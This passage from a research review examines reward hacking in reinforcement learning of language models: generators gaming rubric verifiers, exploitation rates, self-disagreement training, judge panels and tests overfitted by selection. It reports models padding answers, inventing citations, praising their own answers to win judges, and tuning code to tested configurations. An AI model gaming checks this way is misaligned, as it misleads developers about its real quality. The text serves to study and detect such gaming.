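With both rules in place, a four-billion-parameter model learned to write better solutions as well as to choose between them. On three sets of programming problems, its first attempts succeeded 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more often than those of a model trained only to write. The write-only model had written eight solutions per problem in training, compared with four for the other model, so the gain didn't come from more practice at writing.

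Retraining separate models can also let old exploits return. Suppose a verifier learns to reject padding, and the generator switches to false citations. If developers then retrain the verifier only on the latest outputs, it may stop rejecting padding, and the generator can start padding again. Keeping examples of old exploits in the verifier's training data reduces this risk.

### A model that argues against itself

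In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) have a model answer a question and then, in a separate context, argue against its own answer, even if the answer looks right. The model then returns to its first role, rules on whether the objection's answer is correct, and gives a final answer. A program checks the answers against a key and also checks the ruling. Training rewards the first answer, the ruling and the final answer, but never the objection, so the model has no incentive to make its objections weak.

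The model loses 1.9 points whether it wrongly gives up a correct answer or wrongly keeps an incorrect one. If the first answer is right and the objection wrong, the model earns 2.4 for rejecting the objection and keeping its answer (1 each for the first and final answers, and 0.4 for the correct ruling on the objection). If it gives in, it earns 0.5, because it loses the rewards for the final answer and the ruling and incurs a penalty of 0.5. If the objection is right and the first answer wrong, it earns 1.4 for accepting the correction and −0.5 for refusing it.

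The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, in several ways and measured how often its final answer was right after a challenge. Before training, the average over nine public tests was 50.0%.

| Training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model argues against its own answer | 5.9 |
| A larger, fixed model argues against the answer | 5.1 |
| The challenge doesn't depend on the answer | 2.7 |
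| The model judges its own answer, with no challenge | 2.4 |
| Reward for the first answer only | 0.1 |

Removing the content of the disagreement reduced the gain by a little over half. But a ruling on an empty challenge can't be checked in the same way, so this version also removed part of the reward, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the content. In another experiment, the model had to make a ruling but earned nothing for a correct one. Accuracy after a challenge was 70.5%, compared with 73.5% for the full method and 62.8% before training. Rewarding correct rulings therefore accounted for only a minority of the gain in accuracy after a challenge.

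Some of the improvement came with a greater reluctance to accept correction. On a test with 17 challengers, the model kept a correct answer against a wrong challenge 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%, but it accepted a correct challenge to a wrong answer only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. At these rates, training improves the outcome of such disputes only if the model's initial answer is right in more than about 46% of them. The untrained model might do better against a much better informed challenger because it gives in more readily, although Abbasloo and Cheng found that the trained model did better against almost all of their outside challengers, including some stronger than itself.

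### The contest or the anchor?

Wu and colleagues tested whether the gains came from training against an adapting opponent or from the outside signal. Using a four-billion-parameter generator, they removed the signal in one test and stopped the opponent from adapting in another, to see whether the gains survived. They also counted the claims in the biographies the generator wrote.

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
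|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic, with random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic, with real verdicts | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Retrained critic, with real verdicts | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With random verdicts, the whole gain disappeared. With a frozen critic, the share of correct claims was as high as with a retrained one, but partly because the generator said less. It lost about two correct claims per biography, while the generator with the retrained critic gained two. Which result is better depends on whether readers want fewer errors or more information. The frozen critic also became easier to evade. Late in training, about 81% of the claims it challenged were acceptable, compared with about 60% for the retrained critic.

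Retraining the critic also gave better results on programming, but the difference was small. On a standard test of 164 problems, the generator solved one more problem than before with a frozen critic, and three more than before with a retrained one.

Other experiments confirm that a contest needs an anchor for the quality it is meant to improve. When Damani and colleagues rewarded bug fixes only for looking human, the fixes stayed small but were correct no more often, because the human examples anchored only their style. In a version of self-disagreement that rewarded only the first answer, the model still went through the whole exchange, but its accuracy after a challenge was 61.8%, no better than before training.

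The evidence that the opponent has to adapt is weaker. In the self-disagreement experiments, a fixed outside model worked almost as well as the model's own changing objections, and the 95% intervals overlap widely (3.7 to 6.5 points, against 4.6 to 7.2). Singh and colleagues provide the clearest support for adaptation. They trained one judge on the model's current solutions and another on a fixed set from before training, using tests to supply the correct verdicts for both. The judge trained on current solutions led to better results on all three sets of problems, which fits the earlier finding that online updating beats a fixed dataset once the generator has changed.

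Most of the measured gain thus depends on the anchor, while the contest determines how much training gains from each check. Retraining the opponent is most useful when checks are expensive or when the generator has learned to avoid the faults that a fixed critic detects. Debate is a partial exception, because the opponent helped even though the only reward was a fallible judge's opinion, but that judge could still check the debaters' claims against passages from the story. These experiments give no reason to expect that retraining the verifiers will keep a generator honest on tasks where nobody can check any of the disputed claims.

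## How can one tell real improvement from gaming?

The training score rises whether the generator improves or games the verifiers, so developers need a measure of quality that is not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested several such measures on open-ended medical and science questions, which have no answer key.

### One verifier for training, three judges for evaluation

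Each question comes with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". The training verifier marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward. For each subject, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B.

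A panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the generator's outputs against the rubrics used in training, but their verdicts never affected training. Since the outputs and rubrics were identical, any gap between the training score and the panel's score had to come from the verifiers. On outputs from the untrained generator, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92% in both subjects.

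Training against the weak verifier still led to some real improvement, as judged by the panel. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then stalled while the training score kept rising.

### The exploitation rate

To find out what training was teaching at each stage, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training verifier marks it as met at one checkpoint but didn't at the previous one. Then

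exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the training verifier newly credits four criteria for an answer about a child's fever.

| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Judges who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose for the child's weight | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Lists three warning signs | 4 | 0 of 3 |
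| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Explains why aspirin is unsafe | 3 | 0 of 3 |

The judges unanimously reject criteria with a total weight of 7 out of 15, so the exploitation rate is 47%. If two rejections were enough, it would be 67%. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the measure conservative, unless they are all too strict in the same way.

The rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science under the weak verifier. It showed no upward trend under the strong one, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem in medicine. Their rate under the weak verifier also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored these generators higher overall.

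The rate can rise even if the generator isn't gaming the verifier more often. Suppose an early window has 60 deserved new credits and 40 undeserved ones, and a later window has 20 deserved and 40 undeserved. The rate rises from 40% to 67% only because real progress has slowed. Some credits are also new by chance, since the generator writes a fresh answer at each checkpoint. Developers should read the rate alongside the panel's score, which shows whether the generator is still improving.

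HealthBench, which used physician-written rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader, provided a separate check on the medical runs. Under the weak verifier, the generator's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. By these scores, it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper's text gives a quarter. Under the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Each configuration had only one training run, so the size of the decline could differ in another run.

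### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training verifier newly credited a criterion and all three judges rejected it. GPT-5.4 described why the verifier had failed in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types.

| Type of mistake | Share of cases | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a dose and a maximum per day, but the answer gives only the dose |
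| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends a scan, and the verifier assumes the required reason for it |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires a specific drug interaction, but the answer only mentions side effects |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This suggests that developers could reduce the mistakes by splitting compound criteria into separate ones and telling the verifier to quote the passage that meets each criterion, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this. The descriptions came from a member of the panel, which had already ruled against the training verifier, so they don't independently confirm that the panel was right.

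### A signal from the generator's own probabilities

Running three judges at every checkpoint may be too expensive. The self-internalisation gap needs no judge, and measures how closely the generator's ordinary answers resemble those it would write if given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the generator writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its input. The researchers then calculate how probable the generator finds these answers with the rubric and without it:

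gap = average of [ log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt and rubric) ]

Both logarithms are averages per token. If an answer has an average log-probability of −0.6 with the rubric and −1.0 without it, the gap is −0.4. If training then raises the log-probability without the rubric to −0.8 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap narrows to −0.2. A gap of zero would mean that removing the rubric makes no difference, on average, to the probability the generator assigns to these answers. The gap with its sign reversed is an estimate of the KL divergence per token between the generator's output distributions with and without the rubric.

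The gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 across the four main runs. Two quantities that both rise through most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not indicate when to stop training under the weak verifier.

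A developer can save checkpoints, calculate the gap for each, and keep the one where it is closest to zero. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, across three sizes of generator, the checkpoint chosen this way had a panel reward at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. Choosing by training score gave a panel reward between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best. Early stopping therefore helped only a little in these runs, though it might help more where quality falls further.

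The gap would be misleading if it closed because the answers written with the rubric got worse. The researchers tested for this in the runs with the weak verifier. In medicine, the panel's score for answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, far above the best score for ordinary answers. Longer answers didn't explain the result either, since answers grew most under the weak verifier, where the gap stopped closing.

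### When the rubric itself is at fault

A generator can also genuinely satisfy a rubric and still write worse answers. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the three judges pairs of answers to 500 medical questions, one from the base model and one from the final model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. They picked a winner both with and without the rubric on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these they chose the trained model when using the rubric and the base model when not.

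The judges working without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. Criteria for including required content carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors and other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of content criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As answers met more content criteria, they contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims in total. The proportion of claims that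 were false was almost unrelated to how many content criteria an answer met.

This explanation rests on correlations, but results on the HealthBench questions offer some support. Avoiding faults carried 22.5% of the weight there, and the average overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The researchers have not yet tested the obvious remedy of training with a more balanced rubric.

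The judges who worked without the rubric still had a prompt that named the five specific qualities in the table and told them to pay special attention to factual correctness. It also told them to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. This prompt disadvantages the trained model, and a reader who wants wide coverage might reasonably disagree with it. The experiment shows that two plausible standards lead the same judges to opposite conclusions, but it doesn't establish which answers patients or doctors would find more useful.

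Disagreement within the panel could not have revealed this conflict. When all the judges use the same rubric, they all miss whatever it omits, so they can apply every criterion correctly, agree with one another and still prefer the worse answer. A fourth judge with the same rubric would not help, but changing the judges' instructions does, as it did in *OPD Before RL*.

The self-internalisation gap has the same limitation, because it compares ordinary answers with answers written to satisfy the rubric. Under the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the base model. HealthBench scores also rose in that run, because HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics.

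### Exact answers, human audits and unseen panels

Other checks detect different errors, so developers can choose between them by the kind of gaming they suspect.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answers or tests | Wrong results that judges like | Anything the key or tests don't cover |
| Human audit | Faults that nobody put in the rubric | Faults that deceive people, and small changes in quality |
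| Training verifier against an unseen panel | Mistakes specific to the training verifier | Mistakes all the judges share, including those in a common rubric |
| Same judges with and without the rubric | Qualities that the rubric omits | Preferences the judges have in both cases |
| Self-internalisation gap | The point at which learning from the rubric stalls | Faults in the rubric |

Exact answers are the most reliable check where they exist, because no style of writing can make a wrong number right. But they cover only what they test. For example, a test of whether a robot put a cup on a shelf doesn't detect what its arm knocked over on the way. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, found that across benchmarks with a separate safety check, robots that complete more tasks are not safer.

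Human audits can detect faults that nobody anticipated. To audit training, developers can mix outputs from before and after it, hide which is which, and ask people to compare them. The sample has to be fairly large, because with 100 comparisons the margin of error on an even win rate is about ten percentage points, and reducing it to five takes about 384. Reviewers also need enough time and evidence, since Wen and colleagues found that training could make hurried reviewers approve more wrong answers. If developers use the audit results in training, they need separate audits for evaluation.

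Wan and colleagues recommend a version of the unseen-panel check for robots. At each checkpoint, developers take the attempts that the training verifier passed and report what fraction an unseen panel rejects. They also calculate how much of the gain transfers:

transfer = (rise in the panel's score) / (rise in the training score)

If the training score rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and the panel's from 0.35 to 0.45, transfer is 0.25, meaning the panel's score rose a quarter as much as the training score. A negative value means that the panel's score fell while the training score rose. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can hide a decline. The panel's score might have reached 0.55 halfway through the run and then fallen to 0.45, and transfer would still be 0.25. According to the survey, nobody has yet measured how far a robot can be trained against a learned verifier before the verifier's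 score stops reflecting how well the robot does the task.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran a check of this kind every 20 training steps on language models. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, marked the same answers. On hard HealthBench questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak.

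The direction of the curves is more informative than the distance between them. If Claude were stricter by a constant amount, its curve would be lower but would still rise with the other. A bias that changes with the outputs could make Claude's curve fall while the other rises, for instance if Claude became unfairly harsh as the answers grew more formulaic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also read the outputs. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports Claude's falling scores.

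One remedy is to drop a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no shortcut raises the reward every time. This barely changed the peak of Claude's score, but it slowed the later decline, raising the score by up to seven points late in training.

### How held-out checks wear out

A check is held out only while nobody acts on its results. If developers use a panel to decide when to stop, which checkpoint to release or which repair to keep, they select for whatever the panel approves, including what it approves by mistake.

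As with best-of-K, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. For ten equally good checkpoints with independent errors of about 0.01, the highest score overstates quality by about 0.015 on average. The HealthBench decline in the weak-verifier run was roughly the same size, and measuring it from the highest score exaggerates it for the same reason. But the HealthBench scores rose and fell fairly smoothly over many checkpoints, which noise alone would be unlikely to produce. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends using separate test items to choose a system and to report its performance. A developer could similarly use one panel for daily decisions and keep another, with different prompts, for a single final evaluation.

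*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows that selection alone can make even exact tests a less reliable measure of real improvement. Three language models repeatedly rewrote small programs for a graphics chip, and an automatic loop kept each new version that was correct and faster on a fixed set of configurations. Nobody told the models to game the tests, and their parameters never changed. Of 53 programs that became faster on the tested configurations, 16 showed no real improvement on an unseen one. Two of these were harmless, because the hardware left no room for a speed-up. Most of the others contained code tuned to the tested configurations. One ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on those configurations but only 0.90 times as fast on the unseen one.

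Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the unseen configuration, and four of the winning programs contained special code for it. These four passed the held-out test easily. When Gallego repeated the tasks without revealing the configuration, the special code disappeared. In one case, speed on the unseen configuration fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times.

The test set also leaks information in a less obvious way, because each answer to the question "is the new version better?" reveals one bit about it, and these bits add up. Gallego proves that a score's possible inflation grows in proportion to √(k/N), where k is the number of bits revealed and N is the number of test items. Four times as many decisions can therefore double the inflation, and it takes four times as many test items to offset that. The bound describes the worst case, in which the generator can exploit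 every bit.

Fresh test items don't help if the held-out judge favours the same behaviour as the training verifier. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a generator extra reward for praising its own answers. It scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a generator trained without the bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers (10.5 against 8.5), so anyone relying on that judge would have picked the generator that was worse at following instructions. The researchers suspect that the judge favoured the self-praise they had rewarded.

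Choosing judges from different companies reduces this risk by an uncertain amount. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provided only 3.51 independent votes, even when they were unanimous, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate shared errors. A panel of three provides 2.1 independent votes at the average correlation implied by that figure, and 1.7 at the correlation Kohli measured. The two-anchor method can estimate a panel's shared error, but only with outside measures whose errors are independent.

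Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, using a score that averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria (macro-F1). The three judges on the panel scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong training verifier scored 80.2, and the weak one scored 76.3. By this test, the panel judged better than the weak verifier but no better than the strong one, so when the panel and the strong verifier agree, they may be making some of the same mistakes.
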